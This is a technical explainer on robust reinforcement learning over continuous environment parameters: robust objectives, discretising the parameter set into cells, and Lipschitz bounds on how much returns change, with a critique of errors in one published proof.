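# Approximating robust reinforcement learning objectives by dividing a continuous environment parameter space into cells

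## What is a robust objective over continuous environment parameters?

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible from its environment. Engineers usually run the trials in a simulator, since trials on a real robot take time and can damage it. The simulator needs values for masses, friction coefficients and delays, and these never match the real robot's values exactly. Robust reinforcement learning therefore searches for a controller that does well over a whole range of values. This search requires a robust objective, which is a single number that measures how well a controller does over that range.

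A continuous range contains infinitely many environments, so no program can evaluate the objective by running all of them. One way to approximate the objective is to divide the range into cells and test the controller at one point in each.

### The decision process and its parameter

The standard model of a controller's task is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule $T$ that gives the probabilities of the next state, and a reward function $R$. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. For a walking robot, the state might be the joint angles and velocities, the action a set of motor torques, and the reward the forward speed. A policy $\pi$ maps each state to an action or to a probability distribution over actions.

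An episode is one run of a policy from a starting state to the end of the task. The discounted sum of its rewards $r_0, r_1, r_2, \dots$ is $r_0+\gamma r_1+\gamma^2 r_2+\dots$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. Discounting makes later rewards count for less and keeps an endless sum finite. If every step gives a reward of 1, the endless sum is 10 when $\gamma=0.9$ and 100 when $\gamma=0.99$.

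Now let the robot's density and the friction of the ground be unknown. In the test settings of You, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *User-Oriented Robust Reinforcement Learning*, density runs from 750 to 1250 and friction from 0.5 to 1.1 for most of the simulated robots. The pair (density, friction) is the environment parameter $p$, and the rectangle of possible pairs is the parameter set $P$. In general $P$ is a bounded set of vectors with $d$ components. Both the transition rule and the reward may depend on $p$. At the start of an episode the simulator draws $p$ from a probability distribution $D$ on $P$ and holds it constant until the episode ends. The policy does not receive $p$ as an input, so one policy has to serve for light robots on slippery ground and heavy robots on rough ground alike. Its return in the environment with parameter $p$ is the expected discounted sum of rewards there:

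$$J(\pi,p)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1},p)\,\Big|\,\pi\Big].$$

Holding $p$ constant within an episode suits many real cases. *Max-Min Off-Policy Actor-Critic Method Focusing on Worst-Case Robustness to Model Misspecification* (Tanabe, Fukuchi and colleagues, 2022) gives two examples: mass-produced robot arms that differ slightly because of manufacturing error, and a single arm that ages too slowly to change noticeably during one episode.

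A policy trained at a single best guess of $p$ can fail badly. In *EPOpt*, Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues (2016) trained separate policies for a simulated one-legged hopper at torso masses of 3, 6 and 9. With each policy, the hopper fell when its torso mass differed only slightly from the training mass. A policy trained on a spread of masses around 6 kept the hopper upright over the whole tested range.

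### Turning many returns into one score

For a fixed policy $\pi$, $J(\pi,p)$ is a function of $p$ on $P$. An objective can reduce this function to one number in several ways.

The simplest objective is the mean return $\mathbb{E}_{p\sim D}[J(\pi,p)]$. Domain randomisation, the common practice of drawing $p$ at random for each training episode, maximises this mean. However, a policy with a high mean return can still have a very poor return in some environments.

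The **worst-case objective** is $\inf_{p\in P}J(\pi,p)$. It requires only the set $P$, not a distribution $D$, and it guarantees that if the real machine corresponds to some $p$ in $P$, its expected return is at least this number. You et al. object that the worst environment is often extremely rare, so the policy gives up return in nearly every environment to protect against it. The score also depends heavily on where the engineer draws the boundary of $P$, since adding one extreme environment can lower it a great deal.

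**CVaR.** Conditional value at risk is the mean return over the worst fraction $\beta$ of environments. If $y$ is the level that a share $\beta$ of the returns does not exceed, then

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\beta(\pi)=\frac{1}{\beta}\int_{\{p:\,J(\pi,p)\le y\}}D(p)\,J(\pi,p)\,dp .$$

Rajeswaran and colleagues train for this objective as a softer form of the worst case. Their formula omits the factor $1/\beta$, which changes the scale of the score but not the ranking of policies.

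**Rank-weighted.** You and colleagues weight each environment by how badly the policy does there relative to the others. The rank of $p$ is $h(\pi,p)=\Pr_{p'\sim D}[J(\pi,p')\le J(\pi,p)]$, which is near 0 for the worst environments and 1 for the best. A non-increasing function $W$ on $[0,1]$ turns ranks into weights:

$$\mathcal{E}(\pi)=\int_P D(p)\,J(\pi,p)\,W\big(h(\pi,p)\big)\,dp,\qquad\text{for example } W(x)=(k+1)(1-x)^k .$$

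With $k=0$, every environment has equal weight and the score is the average. As $k$ grows, the weight concentrates near rank zero and the score approaches the worst case, provided that $D$ covers all of $P$ and $J$ is continuous. At $k=21$, the worst tenth of environments has about 90 per cent of the weight. CVaR fits the same formula, with $W$ equal to $1/\beta$ up to rank $\beta$ and zero beyond it.

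A **distributionally robust** objective is for an engineer who distrusts $D$ itself. The engineer specifies an ambiguity set $\mathcal{U}$ of distributions on $P$, any of which might be the true one. The objective is the lowest mean return over that set, $\inf_{Q\in\mathcal{U}}\mathbb{E}_{p\sim Q}[J(\pi,p)]$. This equals the average objective if $\mathcal{U}$ contains only $D$, and the worst-case objective if $\mathcal{U}$ contains every distribution on $P$, because the most harmful distribution then puts all its probability on the worst environments.

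A small example shows how much these scores can differ. Suppose there are five equally likely environments. Policy A has returns of 20, 60, 80, 90 and 100 in them, and a cautious policy B has a return of 50 in each.

| Objective | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 70 | 50 |
| Rank-weighted, $k=1$ | 54.8 | 50 |
| Distributionally robust, up to 0.2 of probability moved | 54 | 50 |
| CVaR, worst 40 per cent | 40 | 50 |
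| Rank-weighted, $k=21$ | 20.3 | 50 |
| Worst case | 20 | 50 |

With finitely many environments, each one covers an interval of ranks as wide as its probability, and its weight is the integral of $W$ over that interval. For $k=1$, the weights from worst to best are 0.36, 0.28, 0.20, 0.12 and 0.04, which gives policy A a value of 54.8. In the distributionally robust row, the most harmful shift moves all the probability from the environment with return 100 to the environment with return 20. CVaR averages the two lowest returns, 20 and 60.

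So which policy is better depends on the objective. A is better by the first three scores and B by the rest. The switch comes early, with the rank-weighted score of A already down to 45.5 at $k=2$.

### One parameter for the whole episode, or a new choice at every state

Much of the theory of robust decision processes uses a different model, in which the transition probabilities themselves are uncertain (Iyengar, 2005; Nilim and El Ghaoui, 2005, *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*). In Iyengar's version, each state $s$ and action $a$ has its own set $\mathcal{Q}(s,a)$ of possible next-state distributions, and a hypothetical adversary picks the one that hurts the policy most. The key assumption, called rectangularity, is that the adversary's choice at one state and action does not restrict its choices at any other. *Time-Constrained Robust MDPs*,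 by Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues, gives the example of a pendulum with unknown mass and rod length. Under rectangularity, the pendulum could have one mass and length at one time step and quite different ones at the next.

Unrealistic as that is, it makes the problem tractable. Dynamic programming solves a long decision problem backwards, by finding the value of every later state first and then choosing the best current action. Under rectangularity the worst case splits in the same way. The adversary's total damage is smallest-reward-now plus smallest-value-later, with no trade-off between the two, and the optimal value $V$ satisfies the robust Bellman equation

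$$V(s)=\max_a\ \inf_{q\in\mathcal{Q}(s,a)}\ \mathbb{E}_{s'\sim q}\big[r(s,a,s')+\gamma V(s')\big].$$

Applying the right-hand side repeatedly to any starting guess multiplies the error by at most $\gamma$ each time. The adversary adds a modest amount of computing time. In the technical report *Robust dynamic programming* (Iyengar, 2002), this iteration took between 8 and 9 seconds to solve random problems with 500 states and 10 actions, compared with a little under 5 seconds without the adversary. Shapiro (2014) defines rectangularity as the property that lets a distributionally robust problem decompose over time.

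A single $p$ for the whole episode destroys the split. Suppose the robot crosses a ramp and then a flat stretch. On the ramp it earns 0 with low friction and 10 with high friction, while on the flat it earns 10 with low friction and 0 with high. Ignoring discounting, its total is 10 whichever friction the ground has, so the static worst case is 10. A rectangular adversary sets friction low on the ramp and high on the flat, and the total is 0. In symbols, if the two stages earn $f(p)$ and $g(p)$, then

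$$\inf_{p}\,[f(p)+g(p)]\ \ge\ \inf_{p}f(p)+\inf_{p'}g(p'),$$

and dynamic programming computes the right-hand side. The two sides agree when the same $p$ is worst at every state, for instance if less friction always hurts. Otherwise the rectangular answer is a valid but pessimistic lower bound on the static one, and it may favour the wrong policy.

Iyengar gives a sharper example in the report. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are blue or green in unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball, announces first whether it is green, and later reveals its colour. The unknown share of blue balls, $\alpha$, determines the probabilities at both stages. "Not green" has probability $1/3+\alpha$, and red given "not green" has probability $(1/3)/(1/3+\alpha)$. Their product, the probability of red, is always $1/3$. Rectangularity allows a different $\alpha$ at each stage. If $\alpha$ can be anything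 from 0 to 2/3, the implied probability of red then ranges from 1/9 to 1, even though it is known to be exactly 1/3.

For discounted problems, the difference comes mostly from the rectangular model's omission of the coupling between states, in which one density and one friction coefficient govern every state at once. Letting the dynamics change over time matters less. Iyengar proves that an adversary who must permanently fix one distribution per state and action can lower the return of a stationary policy, one that applies the same rule at every step, exactly as much as an adversary who may change the distribution at each visit. *Beyond discounted returns* (Grand-Clément, Petrik and Vieille, 2023) states a similar equivalence for policies with memory. Both results assume that the adversary chooses independently at different states. On the ramp and the flat, an adversary who permanently fixes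 the friction of each place can still bring the total down to 0.

With coupling, no efficient general method is known. Goyal and Grand-Clément (2018), in *Robust Markov Decision Process*, call the case of general uncertainty sets "known to be intractable". Nilim and El Ghaoui, in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, write that even the finite-horizon game in which nature fixes the transition matrices once "seems to be hard to solve", and they solve the time-varying game as a pessimistic substitute. When $p$ is constant but hidden, the robot's past motion also carries information about it, so the best policy may depend on the history and not just on the current state. You et al., like most work on robots, look for the best policy among those that use only the current state.

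### Why the minimum over a continuum needs an approximation

Without dynamic programming, the direct approach is to search over $p$ for the minimum of $J(\pi,p)$. This is difficult for two reasons. First, $J$ normally has no formula, so a program must estimate each value by running the policy for many episodes at that $p$ and averaging the results. The random error shrinks only with the square root of the number of episodes. Second, every policy update changes $J$, so old estimates go out of date throughout training.

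The other obstacle is that $J$ is generally not convex in $p$, so it can have local minima besides the global one, and following the slope downhill may not find the worst environment. If a hopper does best near one torso mass and falls when the torso is lighter or heavier, its return has a low point on each side of the peak, and a downhill search finds whichever is nearer to its start. Tanabe and colleagues, who search by gradient descent on a neural network's estimate of the return, warn that the policy may become robust around one local minimum and perform poorly elsewhere. They run several searches at once to reduce this risk.

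Discretisation replaces the search over $P$ with a finite list of parameters. We divide $P$ into cells $P_1,\dots,P_n$, each of diameter at most $\delta$, where the diameter is the largest distance between two parameters in the same cell. We pick one parameter $p_j$ to represent each cell and compute the cell's probability $m_j$ under $D$. We then estimate $J(\pi,p_j)$ for every $j$ and put these $n$ estimates into the finite version of the chosen objective, which is $\min_j J(\pi,p_j)$ for the worst case, $\sum_j m_jJ(\pi,p_j)$ for the average, or a sum with rank weights as in the example with five environments. Finally, we improve the policy on that finite objective and repeat, as the user-oriented algorithm of You and colleagues does. For the robot, ten intervals of density and ten of friction give 100 cells. Rescaling both ranges to run from 0 to 1 first is sensible, because otherwise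 a density interval 50 units wide would almost entirely determine the cell's diameter, and a friction interval of 0.06 would barely affect it. After rescaling, each cell has a diameter of about 0.14.

### Lipschitz continuity and two distances between distributions

The return at a representative is a guide to the rest of its cell only if $J$ cannot change much over a short distance. Lipschitz continuity makes this precise. A function $f$ is Lipschitz continuous if there is a finite number $L$ such that

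$$|f(x)-f(y)|\le L\,\|x-y\|\quad\text{for all }x,y,$$

and the smallest such $L$ is its Lipschitz constant. If a robot's return never changes faster than 400 per unit of friction, then two environments whose friction differs by 0.03 have returns at most 12 apart. A return that drops from 100 to 20 the moment friction falls below 0.7 has no finite constant. Continuity alone is not enough either: $\sqrt{x}$ is continuous on $[0,1]$, but its slope grows without limit near zero.

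For random dynamics the output of $T$ is a probability distribution over next states, so a Lipschitz condition on $T$ needs a distance between distributions. The total variation distance is the largest difference in probability that two distributions $\mu$ and $\nu$ give to the same event,

$$\mathrm{TV}(\mu,\nu)=\sup_A|\mu(A)-\nu(A)| .$$

If one engineer thinks that 30 per cent of robots are heavy and the rest light, and another thinks 20 per cent, their distributions are 0.1 apart. The Wasserstein distance also takes account of how far apart the outcomes lie. It is the least average distance by which one must move probability mass to turn $\mu$ into $\nu$,

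$$W_1(\mu,\nu)=\inf_{(X,Y)}\mathbb{E}\,\|X-Y\|,$$

where the infimum runs over all ways of pairing a draw $X$ from $\mu$ with a draw $Y$ from $\nu$. If half the floors have friction 0.6 and half have 0.9, and resurfacing raises the 0.9 to 1.0, half the mass moves by 0.1 and the distance is 0.05.

Wasserstein distance and total variation distance can disagree completely. *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Asadi, Misra and Littman, 2018) compares an environment that randomly adds or subtracts a number $c_1$ from the state with a model that adds or subtracts $c_2$. The Wasserstein distance between the resulting distributions is $|c_1-c_2|$, so it is small when the model is nearly right. The total variation distance is 1 whenever the two distributions have no outcomes in common, however close those outcomes are. A deterministic physics simulator is an extreme case.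 Raising the robot's density from 1000 to 1001 changes the next state only slightly, but the total variation distance is 1 because the old and new next states are different points. For such a simulator, a Lipschitz assumption on the dynamics as a function of $p$ is plausible in Wasserstein distance but unrealistic in total variation.

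## How much does a policy's return change when the environment changes slightly?

The return sensitivity $L_J$ limits how fast the return can change with the environment parameter:

$$|J(\pi,p)-J(\pi,p')|\le L_J\,\|p-p'\|$$

for all $p$ and $p'$ in $P$ and for every policy that training might produce. Test runs at a finite list of parameters can show that $L_J$ is at least a certain size, but they cannot put a ceiling on it, because the return might change abruptly between two tested values. A ceiling has to come from a derivation. The usual ones start from constants that describe a single time step, such as how far the next state moves when friction changes a little, and add up the consequences over the whole episode. One derivation measures changes in the dynamics by Wasserstein distance and another by total variation distance. They require very different things of the simulator and the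 policy.

### The Wasserstein route

Two copies of a robot start in the same state and follow the same policy, one on ground with friction 0.80 and the other on ground with friction 0.81. In general, their parameters $p$ and $p'$ are a distance $\delta$ apart. We first work out how far apart their states drift and then convert that distance into a difference in reward. This takes seven constants, each the largest ratio of an effect to its cause.

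| Constants | Cause | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| $L_{TS}$, $L_{TA}$, $L_{Tp}$ | a change in the state, the action or the parameter | a change in the next-state distribution, in Wasserstein distance |
| $L_{RS}$, $L_{RA}$, $L_{Rp}$ | a change in the state, the action or the parameter | a change in the reward $r(s,a,p)$ |
| $L_\pi$ | a change in the state | a change in the policy's action distribution, in Wasserstein distance |

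Let $\Delta_t$ be the average distance between the two robots' states at step $t$, when we pair the random events in the two runs so as to keep the robots close together. They start in the same state, so $\Delta_0=0$. Three things contribute to the gap at the next step:

- The robots are already in different states. Even with the same action and the same friction, their next states can be $L_{TS}\Delta_t$ apart.
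- Because their states differ, the policy gives them different actions, up to $L_\pi\Delta_t$ apart. This adds at most $L_{TA}L_\pi\Delta_t$.
- The friction differs, which adds at most $L_{Tp}\delta$.

By the triangle inequality the total is at most the sum of the three:

$$\Delta_{t+1}\le \alpha\,\Delta_t+L_{Tp}\,\delta,\qquad \alpha=L_{TS}+L_{TA}L_\pi .$$

The number $\alpha$ is the closed-loop constant, the factor by which one step of dynamics and policy together can enlarge a gap between states. Starting from zero, the gap is at most $L_{Tp}\delta$ after one step, $(1+\alpha)L_{Tp}\delta$ after two, and in general

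$$\Delta_t\le L_{Tp}\,\delta\,(1+\alpha+\alpha^2+\dots+\alpha^{t-1}).$$

The rewards at step $t$ differ for two reasons. The reward function itself depends on the parameter, which accounts for at most $L_{Rp}\delta$, and the robots are in different states and take different actions, which accounts for at most $(L_{RS}+L_{RA}L_\pi)\Delta_t$. The difference in return is the discounted sum of these differences. The direct part sums to $L_{Rp}\delta/(1-\gamma)$. For the part that comes from the state gap, we exchange the order of the two sums:

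$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\gamma^t\sum_{i=0}^{t-1}\alpha^i=\sum_{i=0}^{\infty}\alpha^i\sum_{t=i+1}^{\infty}\gamma^t=\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\sum_{i=0}^{\infty}(\gamma\alpha)^i=\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma\alpha)} .$$

The last equality requires $\gamma\alpha<1$. Under that condition,

$$L_J=\frac{L_{Rp}}{1-\gamma}+\frac{\gamma\,(L_{RS}+L_{RA}L_\pi)\,L_{Tp}}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma\alpha)} .$$

If the reward also depends on the next state, as it does in the definition of $J$, we first average it over the next state. The averaged reward is still Lipschitz, but with larger constants, because a change in the state, action or parameter also affects the reward through the next state. If the starting state depends on $p$, with Lipschitz constant $L_0$, then $L_J$ gains the term $(L_{RS}+L_{RA}L_\pi)L_0/(1-\gamma\alpha)$. The derivation doesn't require $p$ to stay constant during the episode, so the same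 bound holds if both parameters vary from step to step but are never more than $\delta$ apart.

### Why $\gamma\alpha$ must be below 1

The second term of $L_J$ accounts for the new gap of at most $L_{Tp}\delta$ that the difference in friction creates between the robots at every step. After $i$ more steps, this gap may have grown or shrunk to $\alpha^i$ times its original size, while discounting has multiplied the weight of the rewards by $\gamma^i$. Summing over $i$ therefore multiplies the contribution of one new gap by $1+\gamma\alpha+(\gamma\alpha)^2+\dots=1/(1-\gamma\alpha)$. New gaps appear at steps $1, 2, 3, \dots$, with total weight $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, and each unit of gap changes the reward by at most $L_{RS}+L_{RA}L_\pi$.

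The condition $\gamma\alpha<1$ means that discounting must outpace the growth of small differences. With $\gamma=0.99$, the factor $1/(1-\gamma\alpha)$ is about 2 for $\alpha=0.5$, about 9 for $\alpha=0.9$, 100 for $\alpha=1$ and about 198 for $\alpha=1.005$. When $\gamma\alpha\ge1$, which here means $\alpha$ of about 1.0101 or more, this derivation gives no finite constant, although the return may still be continuous in $p$.

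The policy's own constant $L_\pi$ enters in two places. It multiplies $L_{RA}$, which is usually harmless, and it is part of $\alpha$, where it can break the condition. Solving $\gamma(L_{TS}+L_{TA}L_\pi)<1$ for $L_\pi$ gives

$$L_\pi<\frac{1/\gamma-L_{TS}}{L_{TA}} .$$

This condition is very restrictive in ordinary control problems. Suppose the state is a single number that changes by a tenth of the action, $s'=s+0.1a$. Then $L_{TS}=1$ and $L_{TA}=0.1$, and at $\gamma=0.99$ the condition allows only policies with $L_\pi$ below about 0.1. A sensible controller such as $a=-5s$ has $L_\pi=5$, about fifty times that limit.

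The problem here comes from the sum $L_{TS}+L_{TA}L_\pi$ rather than the controller. With $a=-5s$, the next state is $s'=0.5s$, so the true closed-loop constant is 0.5, but the sum is 1.5. The sum adds the sizes of the state and action effects even when they have opposite signs and partly cancel. The derivation also holds with the true $\alpha$, so a direct bound on the closed loop is preferable when one is available.

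The constant $\alpha$ also depends on how we measure the distance between states. Let $x$ be a position and $y$ a velocity, and suppose that under some policy the next position is $0.9x+y$ and the next velocity is $0.9y$. Every disturbance eventually dies out. But if the distance between two states is $|x-x'|+|y-y'|$, then $\alpha=1.9$, because a gap in velocity also creates a gap in position at the next step. If we count velocity gaps twenty times as heavily as position gaps, $\alpha$ falls to 0.95, but $L_{Tp}$ can be up to twenty times larger when the parameter acts on the velocity.

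Discrete actions cause a different problem. In *Metrics and continuity in reinforcement learning*, Le Lan, Bellemare and Castro (2021) set the distance between any two different actions to 1. Their condition for a Lipschitz value function under a fixed policy is $\gamma L_P(1+L_\pi)<1$, which is the condition above with $L_{TS}=L_{TA}=L_P$. They also prove that if the state space is connected, a continuous deterministic policy with discrete actions must take the same action everywhere, because it cannot switch actions without a jump. A policy that brakes or accelerates according to a speed threshold therefore has no finite $L_\pi$, and the Wasserstein argument does not cover it. Random policies whose action probabilities vary smoothly can still qualify.

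$L_J$ must hold for every policy considered, so the relevant $L_\pi$ is the largest one that occurs during training. You et al. assume that a single finite constant bounds $L_\pi$ for all policies in training. An ordinary neural network has a finite constant at any moment, but standard training does not stop it from growing.

### The total variation route

The other derivation uses a single constant for the dynamics, $L_{TV}$. It is the Lipschitz constant in $p$ of the transition rule, measured in total variation:

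$$\mathrm{TV}\big(T(\cdot\mid s,a,p),\,T(\cdot\mid s,a,p')\big)\le L_{TV}\,\|p-p'\|\quad\text{for all }s,a .$$

The two robots again start in the same state. While they remain in the same state, the policy gives both the same action distribution, so we can pair the runs so that they also take the same action. Their next-state distributions differ by at most $L_{TV}\delta$ in total variation, so we can pair the random events to make the next states coincide except with probability at most $L_{TV}\delta$. The probability that the robots have separated by step $t$ is then at most $t\,L_{TV}\,\delta$.

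While they are together, their rewards differ by at most $L_{Rp}\delta$. After they separate we make no attempt to follow them, and allow for the largest possible difference in reward at every later step. Let $\rho$ be the reward range, that is, the highest minus the lowest reward in one environment. Since $\sum_t t\gamma^t=\gamma/(1-\gamma)^2$, the total is

$$L_J=\frac{L_{Rp}}{1-\gamma}+\frac{\gamma\,\rho\,L_{TV}}{(1-\gamma)^2} .$$

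This is a form of the simulation lemma, which relates error in a one-step model to error in the values computed from it. Asadi and colleagues credit the original version, for problems with discrete states, to Kearns and Singh (2002).

Neither $L_\pi$ nor $\alpha$ appears in the formula, and there is no condition on $\gamma\alpha$. The derivation needs only a bounded reward and a finite $L_{TV}$, so the policy may switch abruptly from braking to accelerating, and the dynamics may jump as a function of the state, for instance when a foot hits the ground.

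$L_{TV}$ is infinite for a deterministic simulator whenever the parameter affects the next state at all. As with the robot densities of 1000 and 1001, the total variation distance stays at 1 however close the parameters are, so the ratio $1/\|p-p'\|$ grows without limit as they approach each other. The two robots separate at the first step where friction matters, and from then on the bound allows their rewards to differ by the full reward range, even if their states are nearly identical.

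Random noise in the dynamics repairs this. Suppose the next state is a deterministic function of $s$, $a$ and $p$ plus normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction. Two such distributions whose centres are a distance $c$ apart differ by at most $c/(\sigma\sqrt{2\pi})$ in total variation, so

$$L_{TV}\le\frac{L_{Tp}}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}}\approx 0.4\,\frac{L_{Tp}}{\sigma} .$$

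The noise must act in every direction the parameter moves the next state, because otherwise the two distributions share no outcomes. Halving the noise doubles $L_{TV}$, so a simulator with slight, sensor-scale noise has a finite but very large $L_{TV}$. The factor $\gamma/(1-\gamma)^2$, which is 9,900 at $\gamma=0.99$, then multiplies this constant.

### One identity behind both routes

The two formulas look unrelated, but both follow from one exact equation for the difference in return. The value $V(s)$ of a state is the expected discounted return from that state onwards. Let $V$ be the value function of the policy under parameter $p$ and $V'$ its value function under $p'$. Write $r$, $r'$ for the expected rewards and $T$, $T'$ for the transitions in the two environments, all under this policy, and let $TV$ stand for the expected value of $V$ at the next state. Each value is the immediate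 reward plus the discounted value of the next state, so $V=r+\gamma TV$ and $V'=r'+\gamma T'V'$. Subtracting and regrouping gives

$$V-V'=(r-r')+\gamma\,(T-T')V'+\gamma\,T(V-V') .$$

The last term is the difference we started with, one step later and discounted once. Substituting the equation into itself again and again yields the identity in *Dual-Frontier* (2026), a paper on when an agent can rely on a learned model of its world:

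$$J(\pi,p)-J(\pi,p')=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mu}\Big[(r-r')(s)+\gamma\,\big((T-T')V'\big)(s)\Big] .$$

Here $\mu$ is the distribution of states that the policy visits under $p$, with step $t$ weighted by $(1-\gamma)\gamma^t$. Everything so far is exact. The routes differ only in how they bound $(T-T')V'$, the change in expected future value when one step follows $T$ instead of $T'$.

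If $V'$ is Lipschitz in the state with constant $L_V$, then moving probability mass by an average distance $w$ changes the expected value by at most $L_V w$. The term is at most $L_V L_{Tp}\delta$, and

$$L_J=\frac{L_{Rp}+\gamma L_V L_{Tp}}{1-\gamma},\qquad L_V=\frac{L_{RS}+L_{RA}L_\pi}{1-\gamma\alpha},$$

which is the Wasserstein formula again. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) contains a short proof that the value function is Lipschitz. If a guess at the value function has constant $L$, then one update by the Bellman equation produces a function with constant at most $L_{RS}+L_{RA}L_\pi+\gamma\alpha L$. When $\gamma\alpha<1$, repeated updates bring this number down to $L_V$, whatever the first guess was.

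If $V'$ is not Lipschitz, the Wasserstein distance does not bound the change in expected value. *Dual-Frontier* notes that when a value function can jump, a small error in the position of the next state does not limit the error in value. However, $V'$ still cannot vary by more than $\rho/(1-\gamma)$, so moving a share $L_{TV}\delta$ of probability changes the expected value by at most $L_{TV}\delta\,\rho/(1-\gamma)$, which gives the total variation formula.

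The identity also shows why either formula can be far too pessimistic for a real robot. $L_{Tp}$ and $L_{TV}$ are the largest sensitivities over all states and actions, including those the policy never reaches, but the true difference in return depends on an average over visited states. If friction matters a lot when the robot slides on its side, but the robot almost never falls over under the policy, then $L_{Tp}$ is large even though friction has little effect on the return. This is hard to exploit because $\mu$ depends on the policy and the parameter, while $L_J$ has to hold for all policies and parameter values.

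*Dual-Frontier* also gives a version for episodes of fixed length $H$, in which the value of the remaining steps has its own Lipschitz constant at each time. The sum then has finitely many terms, so it is finite for any $\alpha$, but for $\alpha>1$ the constants can grow exponentially with $H$.

### The sensitivity proof of You and colleagues

You et al. need a bound of this kind for their user-oriented algorithm. They state in Theorem 2 that cells of diameter $\upsilon\epsilon$ are small enough to obtain an $\epsilon$-suboptimal policy, where $\upsilon$ depends on the Lipschitz constants of the dynamics, the reward and the policy. The published conference paper has no appendix and gives no formula for $\upsilon$, only a reference to "Equation (??) in Appendix ??". The formula and its proof appear only in the extended preprint.

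The preprint's proof broadly follows the Wasserstein approach, using the same $\alpha$ and the same recursion for the gap between two runs, but it contains three errors.

The preprint's proof measures the gap between the runs in total variation but multiplies it by $\alpha$, a ratio of distances between states. Such a ratio need not bound the change in total variation. Under the rule $s'=s/2$, two robots a distance 1 apart end up a distance 1/2 apart, so $L_{TS}=1/2$. Their total variation distance is 1 both before and after the step because they are still in different places, but the preprint's inequality would make it 1/2. For total variation, the smallest factor that works for every transition rule is 1, so the inequality can fail when $\alpha<1$. The proof makes the same mistake with rewards, where it multiplies a total variation distance by $L_{RS}$ instead of the reward range.

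The next error is in the infinite sum. The proof treats $\alpha<1$, $\alpha=1$ and $\alpha>1$ separately, and for $\alpha>1$ it uses $\sum_i(\gamma\alpha)^i=1/(1-\gamma\alpha)$ without requiring $\gamma\alpha<1$. It then defines a constant $\mu_0$ as the maximum of the expressions from all three cases:

$$\mu_0=\max\Big\{\frac{1}{(\alpha-1)(1-\gamma\alpha)},\ \frac{\gamma\alpha}{(1-\gamma)^2},\ \frac{1}{(1-\alpha)(1-\gamma)}\Big\}.$$

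This hides the problem. When $\gamma=0.99$ and $\alpha=1.1$, the series diverges and the expressions for $\alpha>1$ and $\alpha<1$ are both negative, but the expression for $\alpha=1$ is 10,890, so $\mu_0$ appears to be a valid finite bound. When $\gamma\alpha<1$ and $\alpha\ne1$, $\mu_0$ is valid but can be much larger than necessary. At $\gamma=0.99$ and $\alpha=0.999$, it is 100,000, while the exact sum $\gamma/((1-\gamma)(1-\gamma\alpha))$ is about 9,000.

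The last error inverts the bound's dependence on the Lipschitz constants. For its Theorem 1, which assumes only continuity in $p$, the preprint defines $\delta_T(\epsilon)$ as the largest change in the parameter that keeps the change in the transition rule below $\epsilon$. Its inverse $\delta_T^{-1}(\delta)$ is then the change in the transition rule that a parameter change of $\delta$ can cause. With a Lipschitz constant $L_{Tp}$, we should have $\delta_T(\epsilon)=\epsilon/L_{Tp}$ and $\delta_T^{-1}(\delta)=L_{Tp}\,\delta$. The proof of Theorem 2 instead sets $\delta_T(\delta)=L_{Tp}\,\delta$, which makes the inverse $\delta/L_{Tp}$, and it makes the same mistake with $L_{Rp}$. Both constants therefore appear in the denominator of the final formula, so the bound gets smaller as the environment becomes more sensitive to its parameter. If the parameter had no effect on the dynamics, $L_{Tp}$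 would be zero and the bound infinite. An engineer who used this formula to choose cell sizes would use larger cells for more sensitive simulators, when those simulators need smaller cells.

All three errors have straightforward corrections. Replace total variation by Wasserstein distance throughout, add the assumption $\gamma\alpha<1$, and put the parameter constants in the numerator. For a reward $R(s,a,s',p)$ with the same constant $L_{RS}$ for the current and the next state, as in the preprint, the result is

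$$|J(\pi,p)-J(\pi,p')|\le\left[\frac{L_{Rp}+L_{RS}L_{Tp}}{1-\gamma}+\frac{\gamma\,\zeta\,L_{Tp}}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma\alpha)}\right]\delta,$$

with $\zeta=L_{RS}+L_{RA}L_\pi+L_{RS}\,\alpha$. This is the general formula for $L_J$ applied to the reward averaged over the next state. The bound is linear in $\delta$, so the central claim of Theorem 2, that the cell diameter can be proportional to $\epsilon$, survives under the added condition. The printed value of $\upsilon$ does not. Neither the conference paper nor the preprint lists $\gamma\alpha<1$ among its assumptions.

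### Lipschitz decision processes before and since

The ingredients of $L_J$ predate robust reinforcement learning on continuous parameters. The earliest use of Lipschitz continuity that Asadi and colleagues list is by Bertsekas in 1975. For a long time the main question was whether the value function is smooth in the *state*, because when a program stores values at finitely many states, smoothness limits how much the values in between can differ from the stored ones. *DeepMDP* (2019), a paper on learning compact representations of states, cites Hinderer (2005) for conditions on transitions and rewards that make value functions Lipschitz. It also cites a 2015 suggestion by Pirotta and colleagues that algorithms approach a near-optimal policy faster when the Lipschitz constant of the decision process is smaller.

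*DeepMDP* assumes that the transition constant $K_P$ is below $1/\gamma$ and derives the constant $K_R/(1-\gamma K_P)$ for the value function of the optimal policy. This is $L_V$ without any policy constant. The policy constant drops out because we can compare the optimal values of two nearby states by taking the same action in both, the one that is best in one of them. This argument does not work for an arbitrary fixed policy. Le Lan and colleagues show which forms of continuity carry over from transitions and rewards to the values of fixed and optimal policies, and give counterexamples for those that do not.

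Asadi et al. took the step from comparing two states to comparing two models. If the next-state distributions of two models are never more than $\Delta$ apart in Wasserstein distance, and the reward depends only on the state with constant $K_R$, then the values differ by at most

$$\frac{\gamma K_R\,\Delta}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma\bar K)} .$$

With $\Delta=L_{Tp}\delta$, this is the second term of $L_J$. The paper shows that the bound is tight when the transition model is deterministic and linear and the reward is linear, so these constants alone cannot give a better general formula.

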